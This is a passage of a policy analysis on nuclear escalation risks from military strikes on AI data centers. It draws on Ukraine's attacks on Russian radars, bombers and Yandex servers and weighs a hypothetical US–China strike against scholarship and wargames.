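Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine on November 19, 2024, between the two attacks on Russia's nuclear forces. It replaced a version from 2020 and lists five conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons.

| Condition, in paraphrase | Ukrainian attacks that arguably met it |
|---|---|
| Russia has reliable information that someone has launched ballistic missiles at it or its allies | None of these |
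| An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces abroad | None |
| An enemy acts against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Armavir, and possibly Spiderweb |
| Conventional aggression critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | None of these |
| Russia has reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a mass attack and crossed its border | Large drone raids, if one reads the text literally |

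The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear-armed state takes part in it or supports it. Russia evidently had Ukraine and its Western suppliers in mind.

The attack on the Armavir radar came before this doctrine, but the 2020 version already included the condition about critical sites. The radar is part of the system that would let Russia launch its missiles before an American attack destroyed them, so damage to it might disrupt a nuclear response. But the attack reduced Russia's warning coverage in only one direction, and Russia has other radars and some warning satellites. Its submarines and mobile missiles could also retaliate after a first strike.

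Spiderweb did not clearly meet Russia's conditions for nuclear use. Bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces, but most of its ready warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which were unaffected by the loss of ten or twenty planes. The condition about mass air attacks does not clearly apply either, because the SBU launched its drones from inside Russia and they never crossed the border in flight.

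The Yandex strikes would meet the condition about critical sites only if Russia's nuclear commanders depended on Yandex's servers, and there is no evidence that they do. The drones that hit the centers crossed the border, as thousands of others have. If crossing the border were enough to meet the condition about drones, Russia would have had grounds for nuclear use on many nights of the war.

Russia's doctrine permits nuclear use in these circumstances but leaves the decision to the president, so an attack can meet a written condition and still fall well short of the nuclear threshold. Russia gives up little by publishing broad conditions. They may make an enemy hesitate, as the American generals' warnings about cyberattacks were meant to do, but they are a poor guide to when Russia would use nuclear weapons.

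### Do attacks on nuclear forces stay bounded?

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after any of these attacks. An optimist could argue that if Putin responded to the destruction of bombers with a conventional bombardment, he was very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a search company's servers. On this view, an attack on data centers would carry very little escalation risk, even inside a nuclear-armed state.

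A pessimist would answer that Russia and its enemies may have been lucky. The American officials who worried about the radars knew more than the public about Russian forces and were not opponents of Ukraine looking for a reason to complain. Their warning shows that they believed there was a risk, but we cannot infer from it how large the risk was. Officials whose job is to prevent a nuclear war will take even a small chance of one seriously, and they may also stress the danger to restrain an ally.

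The absence of nuclear use after Armavir, Orsk and Spiderweb is only weak evidence that such attacks carry a low risk. Suppose these count as three attacks, each with the same independent chance *p* of leading to nuclear use. The chance that none of them would do so is (1 − *p*)³, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 63 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the three outcomes therefore rule out only values of *p* above 63 percent, which were already doubtful before the attacks. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent in the same way would take about 300 attacks without nuclear use.

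The record is more informative if we start with particular beliefs and ask how far it should change them. The table does this for someone who initially thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1 percent or some higher figure.

| Higher figure | Chance of three quiet outcomes at that figure | Belief in the 1% figure afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 53% |
| 10% | 73% | 57% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 89% |

If each attack carries a 1 percent risk of a nuclear reply, there is a 97 percent chance that three attacks will draw none. The evidence counts heavily against the view that an attack on Russia's nuclear forces would probably bring a nuclear reply. But it barely separates a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk, the range in which a government would have to decide. In the worked example at the start, a threatener would accept a chance of war only below 10 percent.

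The assumptions behind this arithmetic are also generous. The attacks were not independent, since Putin decided how to respond each time, and whatever restrained him in 2024 was probably still restraining him in 2025. Ukraine also chose its targets, and if its leaders avoided those that seemed too dangerous, such as a missile base or a command bunker, the attacks they carried out were safer than the ones they avoided. Past restraint could even mislead the next attacker, because a government that has tolerated several attacks may have become used to them or may have decided that it cannot tolerate another.

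The events between an attack and its outcome are a better guide. If an attack had brought a real chance of nuclear war, we might expect to see missiles leaving their bases, unusual alerts, false alarms or commanders asking for authority to fire. There is no public evidence that Russia raised the readiness of its nuclear forces after Armavir or Spiderweb, which favors the optimist. But such evidence could still be secret. The public did not learn about the nuclear torpedoes off Cuba in 1962 until decades later, and Russian archives from 2024 will not open soon.

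The comparison between the attacks is better supported than any estimate of the risk. American officials became alarmed when Ukraine hit radars and bombers, each time because of what Russia might conclude about its nuclear forces, and that reason does not apply to the attack on Yandex. Even if the pessimist is right about Armavir, the danger there came from what the radar does. A strike on a data center would carry the same danger only if the center also served the nuclear forces or the victim valued it as highly as the radar.

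None of the attacks shows Schelling's mechanism working for the attacker. Russia did not offer concessions after Armavir, Spiderweb or Sasovo. The United States, Ukraine's main supporter, was the most visibly worried about nuclear escalation. Shared risk can put pressure on whoever fears it most, and here that seems to have been the United States.

### Why Yandex is a weak stand-in for a rival superpower

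Yandex was far from dominating any rival. According to CNews, its three supercomputers ranked 101st, 134th and 161st in the June 2026 list of the world's 500 most powerful. Sberbank says Russian AI developers are six to nine months behind their American and Chinese counterparts, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russian leaders therefore had no reason to think that losing these data centers would shift the future balance of power against them, so the attacks did not test the strategic-asset hypothesis.

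As in the Gulf, the strikes came during a war, this one in its fifth year. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian power stations, cities and data centers, so it had few new conventional punishments to threaten.

Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons probably made the attacks less likely to escalate. When Russia lost a radar or a bomber, it did not have to fear that a nuclear first strike from Ukraine would follow, and it knew that the United States, which could launch one, had not carried out the attack itself. If the attacker had nuclear weapons, as in a clash between the United States and China, the victim would have to consider the possibility of a first strike immediately. Russia also had reasons for restraint that had little to do with the targets. Nuclear use against Ukraine might have brought NATO into the war and would have angered China and India, which buy much of Russia's oil.

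### The four tests applied to the attacks on Russia

The raids took hours at most, but they did not force Russian leaders to decide quickly how to respond. Putin waited five days to retaliate for Spiderweb, and he spoke of the data center strikes as one of many Ukrainian attacks. The damage to the warning radar at Armavir did not force a quick decision either, but it could leave Russia's president with less time or worse information if a false alarm came later.

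Each attack on the nuclear forces hit a few sites and then ended, but the data center campaign had no announced limit. Ukraine struck five times in eleven days. The Kyiv Independent reported that after the Balakovo strike, the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point taunted the Russians by asking whether they had expected the strikes to stop with Yandex. Russia's own campaign was just as open-ended. Still, each government could roughly predict what the other would do next, because the other had been doing it for weeks.

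The two kinds of attack differed greatly in how close they came to Russia's nuclear forces. The Armavir strike damaged part of the system that warns of a nuclear attack, and Spiderweb destroyed aircraft that could take part in one. The Yandex data centers had no known nuclear role. Of the data center attacks, the one at Balakovo came closest to anything nuclear, but that was a power station rather than weapons. A stray drone there could have caused a serious accident, and Russia's doctrine lists attacks on environmentally hazardous sites among the dangers its nuclear forces exist to deter, though not among the conditions for using them.

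The Ukrainian and Russian governments seem to have ordered these attacks and replies deliberately, and no local commander is known to have acted alone. Washington had less control over Ukraine than either government had over its own forces. American officials had to explain the danger of operations they had not ordered, while Moscow suspected that Washington had ordered them. If a Russian leader had acted on that suspicion, the United States could have faced a nuclear crisis over a decision it did not make.

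## A strike between the United States and China

A strike like those MAIM envisages would, unlike the attacks in the Gulf and in Russia, involve two nuclear powers and an AI project that both may regard as decisive. No government has attacked such a target, so any estimate of the danger must rely on models, exercises, declared policy and research on how a conventional war could turn nuclear.

### How much an attacker would have to destroy

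In 2026 an internet forum contributor published a quantitative model of how long attacks on compute would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. The model relies on forecasts of AI progress that nobody can yet check, but it is more specific than most of the debate over MAIM.

The model measures delay as the extra time a country needs to reach a target level of *effective compute* after an attack removes some of its compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, because a better algorithm gets the same ability out of less computing. The model combines a forecast of the world's chip supply, data on the largest known computing clusters, and a model of how fast algorithms improve. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. The model lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly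 cut off China's chip imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

| Size of attack | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Hitting data centers alone changes little. Hitting chip plants alone gains much more time, but only if it happens early |
| Medium | Both together | The longest delay grows only a little, but the attack stays effective later in the project |
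| Maximal | Both together, then 90 percent of new compute every month | The attack slows development much more |

No attack in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three years. The author roughly estimates that attacks in general gain one to five years.

The delays are short because chip production is growing so fast that most of the compute a project will use does not exist yet. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units but spares the chip plants.

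| Compute the project needs | Time to reach it without an attack | Time to reach it after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 12 months | About 18 months | About 6 months |
| 400 units | 24 months | About 27.5 months | About 3.5 months |
| 800 units | 36 months | About 38 months | About 2 months |

The victim could also pool its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of that compute to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. If the company had 20 of the original 100 units and an attack destroys half of the total, pooling gives it 45 units, more than twice what it had before. In the forum model, pooling nearly offsets the effect of a medium attack, and a minimal attack on the chip supply can leave the leading company better off. A government could pool compute without being attacked, but an attack would give it a reason to do so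 and make the public willing to accept pooling.

These results assume that the victim keeps building at the planned pace. The author concedes that an attack might scare off private investors and insurers, as happened with some insurers in the Gulf, and that building might then slow unless the government paid instead. The model assumes that AI greatly speeds up its own development near the end. If it does not, lost hardware would matter for longer. On the other hand, the model treats a cluster that is hit as lost, whereas Yandex says all three of its supercomputers survived.

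### Motive and means

The forum author expects an effective attack to involve several dozen sites, many with more than one building to destroy. Mazarr puts the number in the hundreds and says neither country could hit so many targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The lower figure depends on companies continuing to concentrate their chips. Vogt and Kollars, in their essay for the Modern War Institute, describe plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, which suggests companies will do so. But a government that expected an attack might make them spread their chips across more sites.

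China has the stronger motive to attack, because it has much less compute and is more likely to fall behind. But the forum author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China would have to destroy more targets than the United States would, with forces less able to reach them, and it would damage the chip supply its own developers rely on.

Chinese leaders may also not want to attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Mueller suggests that they might let the United States develop artificial general intelligence first and then put the technology to better use. Spying would be more useful for that plan than attacking data centers.

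A threat to strike is less believable from either country because China, which is more likely to want a strike, is less able to carry one out, while the United States has less reason to attack as long as it leads in AI. Mueller mentions, however, that a state that already had AGI might attack to protect its advantage, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

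### Small strikes, campaigns and the chance of war

The size of an attack affects whether it can coerce. Suppose, keeping the invented numbers from the earlier worked example, that a single strike takes away a tenth of the project's value to the target and spares the attacker a tenth of the loss it fears. The attacker would accept at most a 1 percent chance of war, but the target would yield only if that chance were above about 7 percent, even if it knew for certain that the strike was coming. A single strike would therefore be too weak to coerce the target at a risk the attacker would accept.

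Now suppose a campaign takes away 60 percent of the project's value and spares the attacker 60 percent of its loss. The attacker would accept a risk of war of up to 6 percent. The target would yield at a risk of about 3 percent if it were certain of the attack, and at about 5 percent if it thought the attack 80 percent likely. This leaves some room for coercion, but only if the risk of war stays below 6 percent, which nobody could guarantee for a campaign against dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country.

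A campaign would also look much like the start of a general war. The attacker would hit targets across the country and would have to strike again as new data centers opened. It could not credibly announce that the strikes were over, because the plan would work only if they continued.

Attacking chip plants too would probably add significant risk, even for an attacker already striking the mainland, though the forum author argues that it would add little. The plants that make most of the advanced chips for American developers are in Taiwan, and China's leading chipmaker has major plants in Shanghai and Beijing. Attacks on these plants would kill more people than a raid on a remote data center and might bring Taiwan into the war.

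### Declared policy on nuclear use

American policy allows a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces or warning systems. The 2022 review said that nuclear weapons must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The Biden administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it because rivals were acquiring non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. The second Trump administration had not published its own review by the end of 2025.

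Neither review mentions data centers. The loss of one remote site would be hard to describe as strategic-level damage, but a campaign that wrecked most of the country's AI industry might qualify. Even then, nuclear use would not restore the data centers, so an American president would have to decide that it served some other purpose.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. A government white paper on arms control repeated the promise in November 2025. Read literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any conventional strike, including one on China's nuclear forces.

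The Pentagon doubts that China would always keep its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In its 2024 report to Congress on China's military, it judged that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the survival of China's nuclear forces or their command, or that has strategic effects close to those of a nuclear strike. This is an American inference about Chinese plans, and the Pentagon has reason to plan for the worst. If the inference is right, a campaign of strikes would be far more dangerous than a single strike, for much the same reason as under American policy.

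The 2025 edition put China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. China's leaders would therefore be under less pressure to use their weapons early than they were in 1969.

### Air defenses on the Chinese mainland

An attacker could hit one or two data centers with long-range missiles. A long campaign against inland sites would probably need aircraft, which would be safer if the attacker first destroyed radars, missile batteries and command posts. These defenses also help protect China's nuclear forces, so destroying them might look like preparation for an attack on those forces.

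In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), Caitlin Talmadge asked whether an American conventional campaign against China could lead Beijing to use nuclear weapons. She found that the campaign would pose a large, though not total, threat to China's arsenal, but she put more weight on what Chinese leaders would conclude about American intentions once a war had begun. If they thought the United States was about to try to disarm them, limited nuclear use might seem the least bad choice, despite their pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

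The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang disagrees in *Assessing China–U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), arguing that enough of China's nuclear forces would survive accidental damage from a conventional campaign to keep deterring the United States. He does not rule out escalation but considers the risk extremely low. China's arsenal has more than doubled since Talmadge wrote, which strengthens his argument about survival. This growth does less to answer her point about intentions, because leaders with plenty of surviving missiles can still misjudge the enemy's next move.

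For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel studied Chinese writings and interviewed Chinese strategists. The strategists doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it started, but they were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. Cunningham and Fravel worry that this confidence could keep China from noticing real dangers. Because of this confidence, an American campaign might also be very dangerous without frightening Chinese leaders as Schelling described.

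Both studies of the military danger assume a major war, such as one over Taiwan. They are good evidence about a campaign against AI sites, but much weaker evidence about a single peacetime strike, which would leave most of China's air defenses intact.

### Sensors and networks shared with nuclear forces

In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton examined attacks on entangled systems, such as satellites that detect missile launches. He identified two ways damage to them could lead to nuclear war, apart from the familiar fear of losing one's weapons. In the first, which he calls misinterpreted warning, the attacker only wants an advantage in the conventional war, but the victim mistakes the attack on its sensors for the prelude to a nuclear strike.

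The second concerns a victim that hopes to limit the damage of a nuclear war by shooting down missiles or destroying them before launch. It needs its sensors to do this, and if it is losing them, it may feel that it has to act soon or give up the chance. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window. His main example is the United States. A Chinese or Russian commander fighting a conventional war would have good reasons to attack its early-warning satellites.

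Wu's criticism of Talmadge also applies to part of Acton's argument. Wu thinks China's leaders would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons first even if the fighting damaged their command system. The weakness of such replies is that they rely on leaders to judge calmly when they can't tell clearly what is happening.

An attack on AI would carry these dangers only if it hit shared systems on the way to the data center, or if the data center was itself a shared system. A Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence calls the extent of AI's integration into American nuclear command "vague". It cites an estimate that the command system consists of more than 250 separate systems with varying degrees of automation. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would improve awareness and speed up human decisions. Washington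 and Beijing have both promised to keep tight human control over nuclear use.

No public evidence shows that nuclear commanders depend on the commercial data centers where companies train frontier models. The closest known link is to weapons research. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. That machine belongs to the laboratory and has no known role in warning of an attack or ordering a launch.

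An attack might make the link closer. The forum author expects a government to move a bombed AI project into hardened sites under military or intelligence control. The next strike would then come nearer to the armed forces' own networks than the first. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility that nuclear powers will declare certain kinds of interference with AI close to their nuclear systems off limits. They would first have to tell each other which systems those were, and neither the United States nor China much wants to do that.

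### Mistaking the attack for an attempt to disarm

China has been building satellites and large radars so that it can launch its missiles before incoming ones arrive. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, its satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and warn a command center within three or four minutes. China could accidentally break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if it mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones and launched its own nuclear missiles in response.

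The attacker's choice of weapon would affect the chance that the other side mistakes a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Some aircraft and missiles can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. The B-2 bombers that struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 can also drop nuclear bombs, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear forces to put on alert. The risk would be greater if China attacked the American mainland with long-range missiles, because most of the Chinese missiles that can reach it are nuclear and American officers would have only minutes to work out what kind were coming.

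The number of weapons would also affect whether China mistook the strike for an attempt to disarm it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. A single missile flying toward an isolated data center would also look unlike a first strike, but dozens of missiles and aircraft approaching from several directions would be harder to distinguish from one.

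The attacker could reduce the danger by warning the victim, as Iran warned Washington before firing at Al Udeid. But a warning would give the victim time to defend the site, evacuate the people and copy the work, which would defeat the purpose of a strike meant to stop the project.

### When the project seems to protect the deterrent

In the most dangerous version of the strategic-asset hypothesis, Chinese leaders believe that an American superintelligence will soon be able to find their missiles and submarines or shoot down whatever they launch. They might then see their own AI project as protection for their nuclear forces and treat an attack on it as the first step toward disarming China.

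The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that such beliefs would be wrong because AGI would probably not give a state high confidence that it could destroy a rival's well-prepared nuclear forces in a single attack. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could move its weapons, use decoys and disconnect its systems from networks. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. The Modern War Institute essay adds that AI could help states hide their weapons as well as find them.

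But leaders act on what they believe, and Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, fears that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. This danger is real, though it would usually build more slowly than the one Acton describes. A state that lost its AI project to a strike could spend the following months building and dispersing more missiles and starting a new project before it faced any choice between using its weapons and losing them.

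Fearon also writes that when the matter is important enough, the target of a coercive threat can respond by creating nuclear risk of its own, or with limited nuclear use. A nuclear power threatened over its AI project could therefore use Schelling's method too, and it may value the project more than the attacker values stopping it. If both governments see their survival at stake, it is not obvious which would back down first.

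### Why both governments might keep control

The best support for the bounded-attack hypothesis is that a strike would leave China or the United States with its government, its armed forces and almost all of its nuclear weapons. Its leaders would therefore have time to check what had happened and consult their allies, usually even if the rival's AI project were advancing quickly.

Distance from cities also keeps casualties down. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of new American data centers are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. But rural sites are not always far from nuclear weapons. Montana has one of the country's three fields of land-based nuclear missiles, and China has steered data centers toward western provinces where it has also built missile silos. Montana and these provinces are very large, so data centers and missiles in the same one may still be far apart.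 Even so, a country tracking an incoming missile might not know at first whether the target was a data center or nuclear weapons.

A strike would also lack, at least at first, the sustained contact between forces that made the Cuban crisis so dangerous. But American and Chinese ships and aircraft already meet in the South China Sea, where a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter killed the Chinese pilot in 2001. After a strike, such encounters would take place while both governments were angry and their forces were on alert.

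After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026, that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a game-theory paper for RAND, suggests that common dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of the technology. That gives some reason to expect both sides to value such contacts.

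A channel made for accidents may not work after an attack. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defense secretary. If leaders did use the AI channel, an attacker could explain what it wanted and what would end the strikes, something Iran failed to do in the Gulf. Like MAIM's escalation ladders, that clarity would also reduce the shared risk.

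Mueller goes further and assumes that wars do not start by accident, which he thinks the historical evidence strongly supports. If he is right, a strike could lead to nuclear war only through someone's decision. A strike would still be dangerous, because frightened or humiliated leaders might make that decision, which is the risk Pauly and McDermott describe. The historical evidence also comes mostly from wars fought without nuclear weapons or early-warning systems that leave a leader a few minutes to choose.

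He is more cautious about where the nuclear threshold lies. He argues that American and Chinese nuclear arsenals should discourage large attacks on AI, but that some attacks would be small, subtle or ambiguous enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear reply. The boundary between the two is uncertain, and "not only to the prospective attacker". This uncertainty is the strongest support in his chapter for Schelling's mechanism, because if Chinese leaders do not know in advance what would make them consider nuclear use, they have some reason to fear their own reaction.

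### Games and exercises about an AI race

Public exercises offer only indirect evidence on how leaders would behave. In the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*, four teams typically represent governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies, and compete for chips, researchers and other resources as AI improves. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that government teams that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this worry has grown over time. They also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable, consistent with the forum model.

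These findings are observations by the people who ran the games, and they do not show how often players attacked or how often attacks led to nuclear war. The developers designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may take those risks more seriously than real officials would. Players also lose nothing in real life if their country suffers losses in the game.

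*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president, in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claimed to have passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

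Participants disagreed about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, some of which would have bypassed normal government procedures. Participants' views on the advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that could make a crisis with China less stable. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

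The exercise is useful evidence that belief in a decisive advantage can shorten deliberation, one of the main protections in the bounded-attack hypothesis. We can learn little from it about what would follow a strike, because the participants advised only one side and nobody played a Chinese government deciding how to answer an attack on its soil. Abecassis's exercises came closer to testing this, since his players sabotaged each other's projects, but he reports what happened to the projects rather than how close the players came to nuclear war.

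More direct work may be coming. According to *U.S. Naval War College's Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute holds multilateral undersea infrastructure wargame*, a report from DVIDS, the U.S. military's news service, the institute will focus its 2027 research on "Data Center Warfare". To test Schelling's mechanism, a game would need separate teams with incomplete information, nuclear forces whose alert levels were only partly visible to them, and subordinates who could act without permission. It would also have to record whether the attacked side gave way because it feared losing control or because it had lost its chips.

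### The four tests applied to sabotage, one strike and a campaign

Sabotage of a training run would carry the least shared risk of the three. It would rarely force a quick decision, because the victim might need weeks to discover the damage and longer to decide who caused it. The harm would normally stay within one project unless malicious software spread, and it could affect nuclear forces only if it reached a military network. Leaders on both sides would keep control of what followed, although the victim might blame the wrong country.

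A single strike would do its damage in minutes, and the victim's leaders would then have days to choose a reply. They could see the extent of the physical damage once the fires were out, but the strike's political limits would remain unclear because neither country has ever openly bombed the other's mainland. The data center would probably have no nuclear role. The risk of a false alarm would be greatest while the weapons were in flight, and it would be higher if they could carry nuclear warheads. Afterward, leaders would have to control their own anger, the public's anger, and forces that might already be on alert. All of these problems would be much worse if the strike came during a crisis over Taiwan.

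A campaign would give the victim some time to think at first, but that time would run out because each new attack would arrive before the victim had finished responding to the last. The attacker could not set a believable limit on the campaign, and might destroy air defenses, sensors and communications that nuclear forces also need. Its aircraft would regularly encounter the defender's, and local commanders would make more of the decisions as communications failed. Of the three, only a campaign would be likely to produce most of the conditions that made the Cuban missile crisis so dangerous. The attacker would face that danger too, and could avoid it by not starting the campaign.
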